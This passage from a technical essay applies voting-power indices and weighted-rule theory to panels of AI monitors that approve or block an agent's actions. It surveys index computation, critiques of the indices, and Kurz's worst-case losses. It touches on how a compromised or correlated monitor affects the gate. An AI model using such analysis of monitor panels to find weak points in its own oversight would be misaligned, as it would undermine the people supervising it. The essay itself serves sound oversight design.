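Raising the quota from 4 to 5 gives the heavy monitor a veto but lowers its Banzhaf index. It has fewer swings because its approval and one light monitor's are no longer enough, while each light monitor has more swings. The heavy monitor's Shapley-Shubik index stays at 60% because it still completes the approving set from three of the five positions in an ordering: the second, third and fourth under a quota of 4, and the third, fourth and fifth under a quota of 5.

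The same effect appears on a much larger scale in the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors, where the United States has 16.49% of the votes. Petróczy calculates that the United States' Banzhaf index is 23.26% when a decision needs half of the votes and 2.90% when it needs 85%. At 85%, the other members cannot decide anything without the United States, but Japan, with 6.14% of the votes and no veto, also has an index of 2.90%. When nearly everyone has to agree, almost every large member is necessary to almost every approving set, so the index hardly distinguishes between them. A designer who limits each monitor's index to, for example, a third therefore has to check for vetoes separately.

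### Computing the indices exactly

For a small panel, a program can go through every combination of votes, whether or not the voting rule has weights. In *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games*, Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald (2024) put the number of steps at about 2^n for each voter, where n is the number of voters. A panel of 20 monitors has about a million combinations, which is easy to compute, but a panel of 40 has about a trillion.

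Swings are easier to count under a weighted rule, because the decision depends only on the total weight of the approving monitors. A monitor with weight w has a swing exactly when the total weight of the other approving monitors is at least q − w and less than q. To count its swings, it is enough to know how many sets of the other monitors have each possible total weight.

In [3; 3, 2, 1, 1], monitor 2 has weight 2 and the others have weights 3, 1 and 1. Its swings are the sets of other monitors with a total weight of 1 or 2. The two monitors of weight 1 form one set with a total of 0 (the empty set), two with a total of 1, and one with a total of 2. Any set that includes monitor 1 has a total of at least 3, so monitor 2 has three swings, as in the table of swings.

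A program can build such a list one monitor at a time. It starts with the empty set. For each new monitor of weight w, the number of sets with total t grows by the number that previously had total t − w. This is dynamic programming, which saves work by storing intermediate results. Mathematicians write the same count as a product of polynomials called a generating function. Each monitor contributes a factor (1 + x^w), and the coefficient of x^t in the product is the number of sets with total t. For monitor 2's companions the product is

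(1 + x^3)(1 + x)(1 + x) = 1 + 2x + x^2 + x^3 + 2x^4 + x^5,

and the coefficients of x and x^2 add up to 3. The Shapley-Shubik index also needs the number of monitors in each set, so the program keeps a separate count for each size.

With whole-number weights and a quota of q, the best earlier algorithms took on the order of nq steps to compute the Banzhaf index of all n voters, and n²q steps for the Shapley-Shubik index. For 40 monitors and a quota of 100, nq is 4,000. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, reduced these step counts to about n + q log q and nq log q, respectively.

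The method builds the polynomial for the entire panel once, using the fast Fourier transform, which multiplies long polynomials quickly. It then replaces the coefficients with running totals, so that the number of sets whose total weight falls in a given range is the difference between two entries. To get the count for one monitor, the program removes that monitor's factor from the product, which takes about q/w steps for a monitor of weight w. Monitors of equal weight share a result, so the total number of steps over all possible weights is at most about q(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which grows like q log q.

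These running times are correct only if arithmetic on very large whole numbers takes constant time. Otherwise, Kakimura and Terai expect an extra factor of n. All these methods also slow down when the weights have many digits, because the quota is then very large. Computing either index is #P-complete, so there is probably no fast method for arbitrary weights. These limits should not matter for AI panels, because small panels need only small weights, and even the older algorithms handle those immediately.

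Panels made up of smaller panels allow another shortcut, which is to multiply a monitor's influence within its group by the group's influence on the outcome. Suppose three groups of three monitors each take a majority vote, and the gate then follows the majority of the groups. A monitor decides its group's vote half the time, and the group decides the outcome half the time, so the monitor's raw Banzhaf index is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Randolph and colleagues point out that this multiplication requires every vote to be balanced, meaning that whenever one set of voters is too small to win, the remaining voters win.

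The invoice rule from the first section, which needs at least one approval from each pair of readers, does not meet that condition. Multiplying would again give 1/4, but the correct value is 3/8, because a reader decides the outcome when its partner rejects, which happens half the time, and at least one reader in the other pair approves, which happens three quarters of the time. Randolph and colleagues generalise the index to handle such cases without listing every combination.

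### Influence under the rule and contribution on data

Neither index depends on how accurate the monitors are. Under any equal-weight rule, each of n monitors gets exactly 1/n, even if one is always right and another votes at random. In *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026) instead calculate how much each classifier contributes to correct predictions on labelled examples.

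In the study, each classifier's vote on each example is already known, and only the group of classifiers taking part varies. When there are two possible labels, a group scores 1 on an example if most of its members are right, 1/2 if they tie, and 0 otherwise. A classifier's contribution is the average change in score when it joins a group of the others. The Banzhaf version gives equal weight to every group, while the Shapley version gives equal weight to every order in which the classifiers could join. A classifier's final value is its average contribution over all examples.

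These are not simple games, so the algorithms for weighted rules don't apply. A tie scores 1/2, which is neither a win nor a loss, and adding a member that is wrong can lower a group's score. For example, one classifier that is right scores 1 alone, but the group's score falls to 1/2 when a wrong one joins and to 0 when a second wrong one joins.

Sarpe and colleagues nevertheless find exact formulas. If c of n classifiers are right about an example and the other n − c are wrong, with C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k things from n, the Banzhaf contributions are

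- (C(n, c) + 1) / 2^n for each classifier that is right
- −(C(n, c) − 1) / 2^n for each classifier that is wrong.

With three of five right, each correct classifier contributes 11/32 and each wrong one −9/32. Only the number of correct classifiers matters, so the running time is proportional to the number of examples times the number of classifiers. On the largest two-label datasets in the study, the method finished in less than a second, while methods based on random sampling could take hundreds or thousands of seconds. With more than two labels, the calculation is slower but still exact.

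The study uses these values to decide which classifiers to keep. In one experiment, the voters were 22 prompt templates for the image model CLIP. The best selections contained at most 17 templates, and ranking templates by contribution worked at least as well as ranking them by accuracy. The method could help a designer choose monitors, but in its current form it suits a gate only roughly because it breaks ties at random, gives all voters equal weight, and treats an unsafe approval and a false block as equally bad.

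Contribution also can't replace influence in a security analysis. If an attacker takes over a monitor, its past votes no longer predict its behavior, but the voting rule still determines how often its vote can change the decision.

### The objection that votes are not coin tosses

Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, argue that power indices look like mathematical definitions but depend on statistical models of voting, usually one that treats each vote as a coin toss. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested that model on American and European elections. If votes were coin tosses, the chance that one vote decides an election among n voters would fall in proportion to 1/√n. In the data it fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the indices overstated the power of voters in large districts.

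The usual reply is that the indices describe a voting rule, not the people who vote under it. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) treats the assumption of independent, equally likely votes as a deliberate abstraction from voters' preferences. To measure influence in practice, one can replace this assumption with the actual probabilities. Napel likewise defends the indices for comparing the roles that a rule assigns, but concedes that they may help little in predicting a particular vote.

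*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which participants traded votes in supervised online chat rooms set up to exclude other political forces. Two standard indices reflected the power of the participants' blocks of votes, while shares of the votes did not. This is weak evidence that the indices work for AI panels, because their monitors normally vote without bargaining.

In Li and Hai's illustration, five monitors each approve 80% of good actions and 25% of bad ones. With the voting rule [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], the heavy monitor's vote decides the outcome 87.5% of the time under the coin model, but for only 59% of good actions and 68% of bad ones under these approval rates. Its share of all decisive votes changes much less, from a normalised Banzhaf index of 63.6% to 57% on good actions and 59% on bad ones. So in this example the raw index is a poor forecast of how often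 the heavy monitor decides, but the normalised index is a fair guide to its relative influence.

The index can misstate influence when monitors' votes depend on each other. Suppose three of the five monitors in a majority vote run on the same model and always agree. Each of the five has an index of one fifth, but the three together decide every vote and the other two have no influence. One remedy is to treat such a group as a single player and calculate its index as a block, an approach that Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues describe for explaining AI systems in *Dimensions of Power* (2026). They warn that values from different groupings are not comparable, because regrouping the players creates a different game. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) instead extends the Banzhaf index to voters with unequal approval probabilities and to teams whose votes are correlated.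 The extended index equals the standard one when all votes are random.

An operator can also avoid the modelling question by counting swings in a log of past votes. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), a study of the German Pirate Party's online voting platform, compared power measured from the voting history with the theoretical indices. This is easy to measure in AI panels, because a gate can record every vote and recompute the decision with any one vote reversed. However, a log covers only past actions and attacks, and a panel that doesn't exist yet has no log, so the indices remain useful at the design stage.

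### Which index suits a panel

Researchers disagree about the indices partly because they mean different things by power. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) uses the standard terms for the distinction. The Banzhaf index measures I-power, the ability to influence whether a proposal passes, and the Shapley-Shubik index measures P-power, a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. Along similar lines, Napel recommends the Banzhaf index when an outsider makes a yes-or-no proposal without regard to the voters' preferences, and the Shapley-Shubik index when the proposal is shaped by bargaining among the voters or in anticipation of their views.

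An action gate is closer to Napel's first case, because the agent proposes a payment, the monitors approve or reject it, and there is no prize to divide. This favours the Banzhaf index, though neither index accounts for the fact that some agents revise a blocked action and try again.

The probability models favor one index less clearly. Monitors that examine the same action tend to agree when it is obviously harmless or obviously dangerous, as voters do in the Shapley-Shubik model. The two indices can differ greatly when a panel has one heavy monitor and many light ones. Petróczy gives one voter 20% of the weight and divides the rest equally among 300 others, with a threshold of half. The large voter's Banzhaf index is 99.89%, and its Shapley-Shubik index is 24.92%.

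The first number is the result of treating each vote as a coin toss. With 300 tosses, close to half of the small voters almost always approve, so the large voter decides the outcome. If p instead varies between 0 and 1, the small voters supply about 0.8p of the total weight. The large voter then decides only when 0.8p is between 0.3 and 0.5, which means p is between 0.375 and 0.625, a quarter of its range. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index for the International Monetary Fund, citing evidence that the Shapley-Shubik index understates the largest member's influence in real bodies of this kind. For a panel of one strong model and hundreds of copies of a cheap one, the coin model seems less plausible than the varying-p model, because the copies will often vote alike.

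Both indices usually rank the monitors in the same order. Napel notes that they can't rank two monitors in opposite orders if one can always stand in for the other, which is true of every pair under a weighted or complete rule. The rankings can differ in panels of specialists. In an example he takes from the mathematician Philip Straffin, an action must pass two separate votes, [2; 1, 1, 1, 1] in one group of four monitors and [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] in another. By the Banzhaf index, each member of the first group has 10.5% of the influence and each light member of the second has 9.6%. The Shapley-Shubik index reverses the order, giving 9.3% and 10.5%.

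Some other indices are awkward for designing a panel. The Holler-Packel index, for instance, counts only approving sets in which every vote is needed, and it can give a heavier voter less power than a lighter one. For most panels it makes sense to use the Banzhaf index first and compute the Shapley-Shubik index as a check. If the two differ widely, the designer needs to find out how strongly the monitors' votes are correlated before relying on either. Neither index measures how strict a rule is, since unanimity and a rule requiring only one approval both give all monitors equal influence.

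## How much influence is lost: the computed results

A designer who allows only weighted rules gives up every influence distribution that only other rules can produce. Kurz calculated the worst-case loss. His study appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in the peer-reviewed journal *Homo Oeconomicus* in 2021.

For each complete rule, Kurz computes the influence distribution and finds the weighted rule for the same number of monitors whose distribution is nearest. The distance between the two is what the designer loses by switching to weights. He then takes the largest such distance over all complete rules with n monitors:

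worst-case loss = max over complete rules c of [ min over weighted rules v of the distance between the distributions of c and v ]

Because of the maximum and the minimum, this number describes the hardest rule to replace, assuming that the designer finds its best weighted substitute. Kurz uses both the Banzhaf and the Shapley-Shubik index, and both the total and the largest deviation, so there are four versions of the number for each panel size. Some influence distributions don't arise from any rule, weighted or not, so he compares weighted rules only with distributions that some complete rule has.

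### Panels of up to six monitors

With four monitors, only three voting rules cannot be expressed with weights, and each has the same influence distribution as a weighted rule. Two of them, the pair-or-pair rule and the invoice rule, give each monitor a quarter of the influence by either index, as the weighted rule [2; 1, 1, 1, 1] does.

The third rule accepts {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {3, 4} and every larger set that contains one of these. Monitors 1 and 4 could be strong models, with monitor 2 as the assistant of monitor 1 and monitor 3 as the assistant of monitor 4. An action then runs if both strong models approve, or if one of them and its own assistant do. The swings are:

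| Monitor | Other monitors approving when its vote decides | Swings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2; 4; 2 and 3; 2 and 4 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1; 1 and 3 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 4; 2 and 4 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1; 3; 1 and 3; 2 and 3 | 4 | 1/3 |

The weighted rule [3; 2, 2, 1, 1] has the same swing counts. A heavy monitor decides in four cases, when the other approvals weigh 1 or 2 in total. These approvals can come from either light monitor alone, both light monitors, or the other heavy monitor alone. A light monitor decides in two cases, when the other approvals weigh exactly 2 because only one heavy monitor approves.

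The Shapley-Shubik values also match. In each of these swings, under either rule, one or two other monitors approve, and with four monitors each such swing counts for 1/12. Both indices therefore give 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A designer with four monitors who cares only about influence loses nothing by using weights, even if the monitors have no clear ranking.

For larger panels, Kurz considers only complete rules. With five monitors, all of these are weighted. With six, 60 are not, but for each one he found by enumeration a weighted rule with exactly the same influence distribution, by either index. One of the 60 requires three approvals, including at least one from two strong models. Under this rule, a strong model has 15 swings, or 25.9% of the influence, and a cheap one has 7, or 12.1%. The weighted rule [4; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1] has the same swing counts, although different sets of monitors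 suffice for approval. By the Shapley-Shubik index, both rules give a strong model 26.7% and a cheap one 11.7%.

### The search for seven and eight monitors

With seven monitors, 14,940 complete rules have no weights, and with eight there are more than 13 million. Kurz had a computer go through all of them. The search has four steps:

1. **List the complete rules.** Because the monitors have a ranking, a short list of sets is enough to describe a rule. It contains the approving sets that stop being sufficient if a lower-ranked monitor replaces any member. For [3; 3, 2, 1, 1], these sets are {1} and {2, 4}. Kurz (2012), in *On the Inverse Power Index Problem*, builds the rules by adding such sets one at a time in a fixed order, so that no rule appears twice.
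2. **Find the weighted ones.** A linear program looks for weights under which the listed sets reach the quota and the strongest rejected sets stay below it. If a partial list already has no solution, no way of completing it has one either. In one example with seven monitors, a single linear program excludes at least seven rules at once.
3. **Store the weighted distributions.** The computer calculates both indices for every weighted rule and puts the results in a k-d tree. This data structure repeatedly divides the points into two groups, first by one monitor's share, then by another's, and so on.
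4. **Search for the nearest neighbour.** For each complete rule, the computer calculates the distribution and looks for the closest point in the tree. It can skip any region that lies farther away than the best point so far. If the distance exceeds the previous record, it becomes the new worst case.

Without the tree, checking each of the 16 million complete rules for eight monitors against each of the 1.4 million different weighted distributions would take about 22 trillion comparisons.

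### The worst cases

The values for up to eight monitors are exact. From nine monitors on, Kurz could calculate only lower bounds.

| Monitors | Total deviation, Shapley-Shubik | Total deviation, Banzhaf | Largest deviation, Shapley-Shubik | Largest deviation, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.0667 | 0.0600 | 0.0167 | 0.0174 |
| 8 | 0.0667 | 0.0567 | 0.0155 | 0.0139 |
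| 9 | at least 0.0634 | at least 0.0562 | at least 0.0130 | at least 0.0110 |
| 10 | at least 0.0634 | at least 0.0552 | at least 0.0123 | at least 0.0106 |
| 11 | at least 0.0591 | at least 0.0552 | at least 0.0109 | at least 0.0100 |

Half of the total deviation is influence that moves from some monitors to others, so a total deviation of 0.0667 means that 3.3 percentage points move. Under the Banzhaf index, 3.0 points move with seven monitors and 2.8 with eight. If the designer instead minimizes the largest deviation, no monitor's share has to change by more than 1.7 points. The weighted rule that minimizes the total deviation may not minimize the largest one, so a designer can't always get both guarantees from the same rule.

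With eight monitors, every worst case includes exactly one monitor with no influence, so these are effectively seven-monitor rules. A panel of eight in which every monitor has some influence loses less than the worst-case figure in the table.

For the Banzhaf index, the largest deviation with seven monitors comes from a rule that approves an action when at least one of these groups approves:

- monitor 1, monitor 2 or 3, and any one other monitor
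- monitors 2 and 3, and any two of monitors 4, 5 and 6
- one of monitors 1, 2 and 3, and all of monitors 4, 5, 6 and 7.

No weights produce this rule, because the sets {1, 2, 7} and {3, 4, 5, 6, 7} are each sufficient, but trading monitor 2 for monitors 4 and 5 gives {1, 4, 5, 7} and {2, 3, 6, 7}, neither of which is sufficient. The swing counts for monitors 1 to 7 are 37, 23, 23, 9, 9, 9 and 5, for a total of 115. Monitor 1 therefore has 32.2% of the influence, monitors 2 and 3 have 20% each, monitors 4 to 6 have 7.8% each and monitor 7 has 4.3%.

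The nearest weighted rule differs from this distribution by 2/115, or 0.0174. Kurz (2012) notes that the swing counts of all the monitors under a rule are either all odd or all even. Another rule with 115 swings in total that doesn't match exactly must therefore differ by at least two swings for some monitor. No weighted rule with a different total comes closer, although this argument doesn't rule one out.

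Whether 1.7 points matter depends on the designer's requirements. If no monitor may have more than a third of the influence, monitor 1 meets the limit with 32.2%, but two more swings out of 115 would put it over the limit, at 33.9%. Two swings are also 40% of monitor 7's influence.

The worst case for the Shapley-Shubik total deviation is a much more permissive rule. Monitor 1 can approve alone, monitor 2 can approve together with monitor 3 or 4, and any four monitors can approve.

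Kurz also counted how many different influence distributions each kind of rule produces:

| Monitors | Weighted rules, Shapley-Shubik | Weighted rules, Banzhaf | Complete rules, Shapley-Shubik | Complete rules, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| 5 | 53 | 57 | 53 | 57 |
| 6 | 536 | 555 | 536 | 555 |
| 7 | 14,188 | 14,720 | 17,973 | 18,600 |
| 8 | 1,364,907 | 1,366,032 | 6,314,952 | 4,616,157 |

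With seven monitors, the 14,940 complete rules without weights add fewer than 4,000 new distributions under either index. With eight, complete rules produce more than three times as many Banzhaf distributions as weighted rules, and more than four times as many Shapley-Shubik distributions. But all the additional distributions are close to ones that weighted rules produce, so they let the designer adjust influence more finely without creating new kinds of panel.

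### Nine to eleven monitors

With nine monitors there are 284 billion complete rules, too many for this search. Kurz instead takes a single complete rule and uses an optimiser to find the exact nearest weighted rule. The distance between the two is a lower bound on the worst case over all complete rules.

The optimiser solves an integer program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. In Kurz's 2012 formulation, each set of monitors has a variable that is 1 if the set is sufficient for approval and 0 if it isn't. Some conditions ensure that an extra approval never stops an action. Others ensure that a set's total weight reaches the quota exactly when its variable is 1. Monitor i has a swing when the variable is 1 for a set with i and 0 for the same set without i, so summing the differences between these pairs of variables counts i's swings.

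In the Shapley-Shubik index, each swing counts for an amount that depends only on the number of other approvals. The index is therefore a linear function of the variables, and a standard solver can minimise the deviation directly. The Banzhaf index is harder because it divides by the total number of swings, which differs from rule to rule. For this index, Kurz asks whether any weighted rule has a total deviation of at most α. If monitor i has s_i swings, all monitors together have s, and d_i is the share that monitor i should have, the condition is

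|s_1 − d_1 · s| + ... + |s_n − d_n · s| ≤ α · s.

For a fixed α, a few extra variables make this linear. The total deviation between two distributions is at most 2, so the search begins with the interval from 0 to 2. It tests the middle value, keeps the half that must contain the answer and repeats. The search ends after a limited number of steps because two different Banzhaf distributions for n monitors can't be closer than (1/(n · 2^n))².

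The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of monitors. Eleven monitors form 2,048 sets, and in Kurz's 2012 tests, a single target distribution for eleven countries took 69 hours with the Shapley-Shubik index.

For the lower bounds, Kurz took the worst rules from the exact search and added monitors with no influence. He suggests that the worst-case loss may fall as panels grow, though he expects this to be difficult to prove. The falling bounds are weak evidence for it. Adding a monitor with no influence can never increase a rule's distance to the nearest weighted rule, because the designer can keep the old weights and give the new monitor a weight of zero. The bounds would therefore fall or stay level whatever happened to the true worst case. Randomly chosen complete rules had much smaller distances, which suggests that the typical loss is well below the worst one but doesn't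 exclude a few bad rules among the billions that nobody has checked.

### The European Council and other realistic cases

The best-known complete rule without weights in actual use is that of the European Council under the Treaty of Lisbon. A proposal passes if at least 55% of the member states support it and together they have at least 65% of the population. It also passes if all but at most three members support it, whatever their population. For n members with population shares p1 to pn, Kurz writes the rule as

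([0.55n; 1, ..., 1] and [0.65; p1, ..., pn]) or [n − 3; 1, ..., 1].

He adds that the third vote has almost no effect on the members' influence. With 27 or 28 members, his method can't guarantee finding the nearest weighted rule, but it found weighted rules within 0.00001 of the Council's distribution for both indices and both distances. Under these rules, at most 0.0005 percentage points of influence shift between members.

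That is less than the uncertainty in the population figures. Kurz and Napel calculated an ideal distribution for the 27 EU members in 2011, in which a country's influence is proportional to the square root of its population. If 50,000 people in Germany had been wrongly counted in France, the total deviation would have been about 0.00006.

They also used this square-root principle to set targets for the smaller European councils of earlier decades, and compared how close each kind of rule could come by the Banzhaf index. The table gives total deviations:

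| Members | Nearest rule of any kind | Nearest complete rule | Nearest weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0519 | 0.0519 | 0.0519 |
| 9 | 0.0053 | 0.0086 | 0.0104 |
| 10 | 0.0026 | 0.0048 | 0.0072 |
| 12 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0052 |

The solver stopped before proving that the last three values for rules of any kind were the best possible. The same is true of the complete and weighted values for twelve members. Other rules can come several times closer to the target than weighted ones, but using weights adds at most about 0.005 to the deviation. With six members, most of the deviation comes from having too few distributions of any kind to choose from, rather than from using weights.

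### Rules that do not rank the monitors

For seven or more monitors, the worst cases cover only complete rules. Including the other rules can raise the maximum loss but not lower it, so Kurz's values are lower bounds on the maximum loss over all approval rules. He left the other rules out because there are more than 470 million of them with seven monitors. This is a serious omission for AI panels, since a panel of specialists often has no ranking.

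Kurz points to a target for which the omission matters. Suppose a designer wants n − 1 monitors to have equal influence and the last one to have half as much as each of them. The target distribution is then

(2, ..., 2, 1) / (2n − 1).

Weights of 2, ..., 2 and 1 do not give the last monitor half a share of influence under any quota. As with the weights 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 earlier, the last monitor has no influence if the quota is even and a full share if it is odd.

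Other weights do better, but they can't hit the target either. Kurz and Napel calculated the best results for the Banzhaf index:

| Monitors | Nearest rule of any kind, total deviation | Nearest weighted rule, total deviation | Nearest weighted rule, largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0386 | 0.1587 | 0.0505 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1136 | 0.0348 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.0855 | 0.0226 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.0667 | 0.0157 |
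| 10 | 0 | 0.0610 | 0.0088 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.0370 | 0.0051 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.0309 | 0.0033 |

(For 18 monitors, the weighted values are the best that the solver found, without a proof that nothing better exists.) From 6 to 18 monitors, some rule without weights always hits the target exactly. With six, it is a rule under which any five monitors can approve, and so can these seven sets of four:

{1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5}, {1, 2, 4, 6}, {1, 3, 4, 5}, {1, 3, 5, 6}, {2, 3, 4, 5} and {2, 4, 5, 6}.

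Monitors 1 to 5 each belong to five of these sets, and monitor 6 belongs to three. As a result, monitors 1 to 5 have eight swings each and monitor 6 has four, which is the intended ratio. (Kurz and Napel's printed list omits the first set, but the ratio would be wrong without it.) No weighted rule has a smaller total deviation from the intended shares than [4; 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1], which gives four monitors 18.75% of the influence each and the other two 12.5% each. Weights can't reduce monitor 6's influence without also reducing that of a monitor that should have a full share.

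The total deviation of 0.1136 means that 5.7 percentage points of influence are shifted, although weighted rules can exactly match the influence distribution of every complete rule for six monitors. With seven monitors, weighted rules miss this target by 0.0855, compared with Kurz's worst case of 0.0600 for complete rules. His 2020 study says the exact match is for the Shapley-Shubik index, but the calculation uses the Banzhaf index. Shapley-Shubik values for six monitors are always multiples of 1/720, so 2/11 cannot be one of them.

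The same results imply that rules without a ranking can lose influence in panels of five or more monitors. Suppose monitors 1 and 2 read the invoice, 3 and 4 read the vendor record, and 5 is a cheap extra check. An action runs if both vendor-record readers and at least one invoice reader approve, or if both invoice readers and monitor 5 approve. Somebody might really choose this rule. The first four monitors have five swings each and the fifth has three, so their shares are 21.7% each and 13.0%. This distribution is 0.0386 away from the target (2, 2, 2, 2, 1)/9, and every weighted rule is at least 0.1587 away from that target, so every weighted rule is at least 0.120 away from this panel's distribution. A plain majority vote is 0.139 away from it, so the best weighted substitute moves between 6 and 7 percentage points of influence, about twice the worst case for complete rules of seven or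 eight monitors.

The loss on Kurz and Napel's target shrinks as the panel grows. They construct weighted rules with weights of 3, 2 and 1 whose total deviation approaches 1/(2n), and others whose largest deviation approaches 1/n². Based on the calculated cases, the best weighted rules appear to have a total deviation of order 1/n, but this is unproven. It also does not limit the loss for other targets. Nobody appears to have calculated the worst case over all approval rules, even for a panel of seven.

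### Distance measured by decisions

No later study appears to have extended Kurz's comparison of influence to larger panels. Related work uses a rule's decisions to measure how far it is from being a weighted rule. Einy and Haimanko take the weight of the heaviest rejected set minus that of the lightest approving set, and choose weights that add up to 1 and make this difference as small as possible. For a weighted rule the smallest difference is negative, because with these weights every approving set is heavier than every rejected one.

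They show that the gap can stay large for complete rules, however many monitors there are. In their example, half the monitors are strong and half are cheap, and an action needs approval from a majority of the strong monitors and a majority of the whole panel. With ten of each, at least six strong monitors and eleven monitors in total must approve. The best weights count a strong monitor twice as much as a cheap one. Five strong and ten cheap monitors then have 66.7% of the weight but can't approve an action, while six strong and five cheap ones have 56.7% and can. This gap of 10 percentage points grows towards one sixth of the total weight, or 16.7 points, as the panel gets larger. Influence is probably much easier to match here, since the distribution has only two values, one for each kind of monitor.

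Einy and Haimanko also prove that if a rule passes the pair test and has d kinds of monitors, with at least m of each, the gap is at most (log2 d + 2)/m. The smallest share of sets that a weighted rule misjudges also approaches zero as m grows, provided the number of kinds stays limited. However, these are results for very large panels. With three kinds of monitors and ten of each, the bound on the gap is 0.36, too loose to help a designer.

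*Simple Games versus Weighted Voting Games* (2018) uses a ratio, α, instead of a difference. α is the lowest possible weight of the heaviest rejected set when every approving set must weigh at least 1. For complete rules, α grows no faster than √n · ln n, which supports the view that they are much closer to weighted rules than other rules are.

The choice of measure matters a great deal for the pair-or-pair rule extended to ten pairs of monitors. Each pair must weigh at least 1, so its heavier member weighs at least 1/2. The ten heavier members together weigh at least 5, but they can't approve anything because they include no complete pair. The rule is therefore very far from having weights by this measure, yet equal weights reproduce its influence distribution exactly, since every monitor has one twentieth of the influence.

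## Finding weights that give a chosen influence

A designer may know how much influence each monitor should have but not which voting rule to use. The inverse power index problem is to find a rule whose influence distribution is as close as possible to this target. Alon and Edelman's *The inverse Banzhaf problem* describes counties in New York State that solve it after every census. Each town has one representative, and the county chooses the representatives' weights so that each one's Banzhaf index is close to the town's share of the population.

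The remaining distance has two parts. The unavoidable loss is the distance from the target to the nearest distribution that any approval rule can produce. The weighting loss is the extra distance that comes from considering only weighted rules. In Kurz's worst cases for seven and eight monitors, each target was the distribution of some complete rule, so the unavoidable loss was zero. With an arbitrary target and a small panel, the unavoidable loss is often the larger part.

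### A target for four monitors

Suppose a designer wants four monitors to have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the influence. Kurz lists every distribution that weighted rules for four monitors can have. The table gives one rule for each, with its total deviation from the target:

| Example rule | Banzhaf distribution | Deviation | Shapley-Shubik distribution | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1; 1, 0, 0, 0] | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.200 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.200 |
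| [3; 3, 1, 1, 1] | 7/10, 1/10, 1/10, 1/10 | 0.600 | 3/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 | 0.700 |
| [1; 1, 1, 0, 0] | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 0.600 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 0.600 |
| [2; 2, 1, 1, 0] | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5, 0 | 0.400 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0 | 0.533 |
| [2; 1, 1, 1, 1] | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.400 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.400 |
| [2; 1, 1, 1, 0] | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.333 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.333 |
| [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.333 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.333 |
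| [2; 2, 1, 1, 1] | 2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 0.200 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.333 |
| [3; 3, 2, 1, 1] | 1/2, 3/10, 1/10, 1/10 | 0.200 | 7/12, 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 | 0.367 |
| [2; 2, 2, 1, 1] | 3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 | 0.200 | 5/12, 5/12, 1/12, 1/12 | 0.267 |
| [3; 2, 2, 1, 1] | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.200 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.200 |
| [4; 3, 2, 2, 1] | 5/12, 1/4, 1/4, 1/12 | 0.133 | 5/12, 1/4, 1/4, 1/12 | 0.133 |

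The last rule is the nearest to the target under both indices, whether the designer minimises the total deviation or the largest single deviation, which is 0.05. It approves when monitor 1 and any other monitor approve, or when monitors 2 and 3 both do. Monitors 2 and 3 get 25% of the influence each instead of 30% and 20%. No rule can match the target exactly, because at least two monitors in a panel of four always have equal influence, so no row contains four different values.

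Three of the voting rules for four monitors cannot be expressed with weights, but they give no influence distributions that weighted rules don't already give. The whole deviation of 0.133 is therefore unavoidable, and requiring weights adds nothing to it.

An obvious shortcut is to use the target as the weights. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the result depends on the quota:

| Quota | Deviation, Banzhaf | Deviation, Shapley-Shubik |
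|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 4 or 7 | 0.200 | 0.367 |
| 3 or 8 | 0.200 | 0.267 |
| 2 or 9 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 or 10 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

With a quota of about half the total weight, the shortcut gives the best possible distribution. A stricter gate that required two thirds of the weight would need a quota of 7. Monitor 1 would then have a veto and 50% of the influence by the Banzhaf index, or 58% by the Shapley-Shubik index, instead of 40%.

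### Targets that no rule comes near

Alon and Edelman proved that even a large panel cannot come close to some targets that give nearly all the influence to a few monitors, although the number of rules grows very quickly with the size of the panel.

Their theorem concerns panels with k main monitors. Suppose the remaining monitors together have at most a share ε of the influence by the Banzhaf index, where ε is less than 1/(k + 1). Then there is a rule that gives those minor monitors no influence at all and whose distribution differs from the original one by a total deviation of at most

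(2k + 1)ε / (1 − (k + 1)ε) + ε.

The proof constructs this rule by rounding. When exactly a given set of main monitors approves, the new rule approves if more than half of the minor monitors' possible vote combinations would lead to approval under the original rule, and rejects otherwise. Since the minor monitors have few swings, most of their combinations already lead to the same decision. The rounding therefore changes the decision for few combinations of the whole panel's votes, at most ε times the panel's total number of swings. Each change alters any monitor's swing count by at most one, so the main monitors' shares change little.

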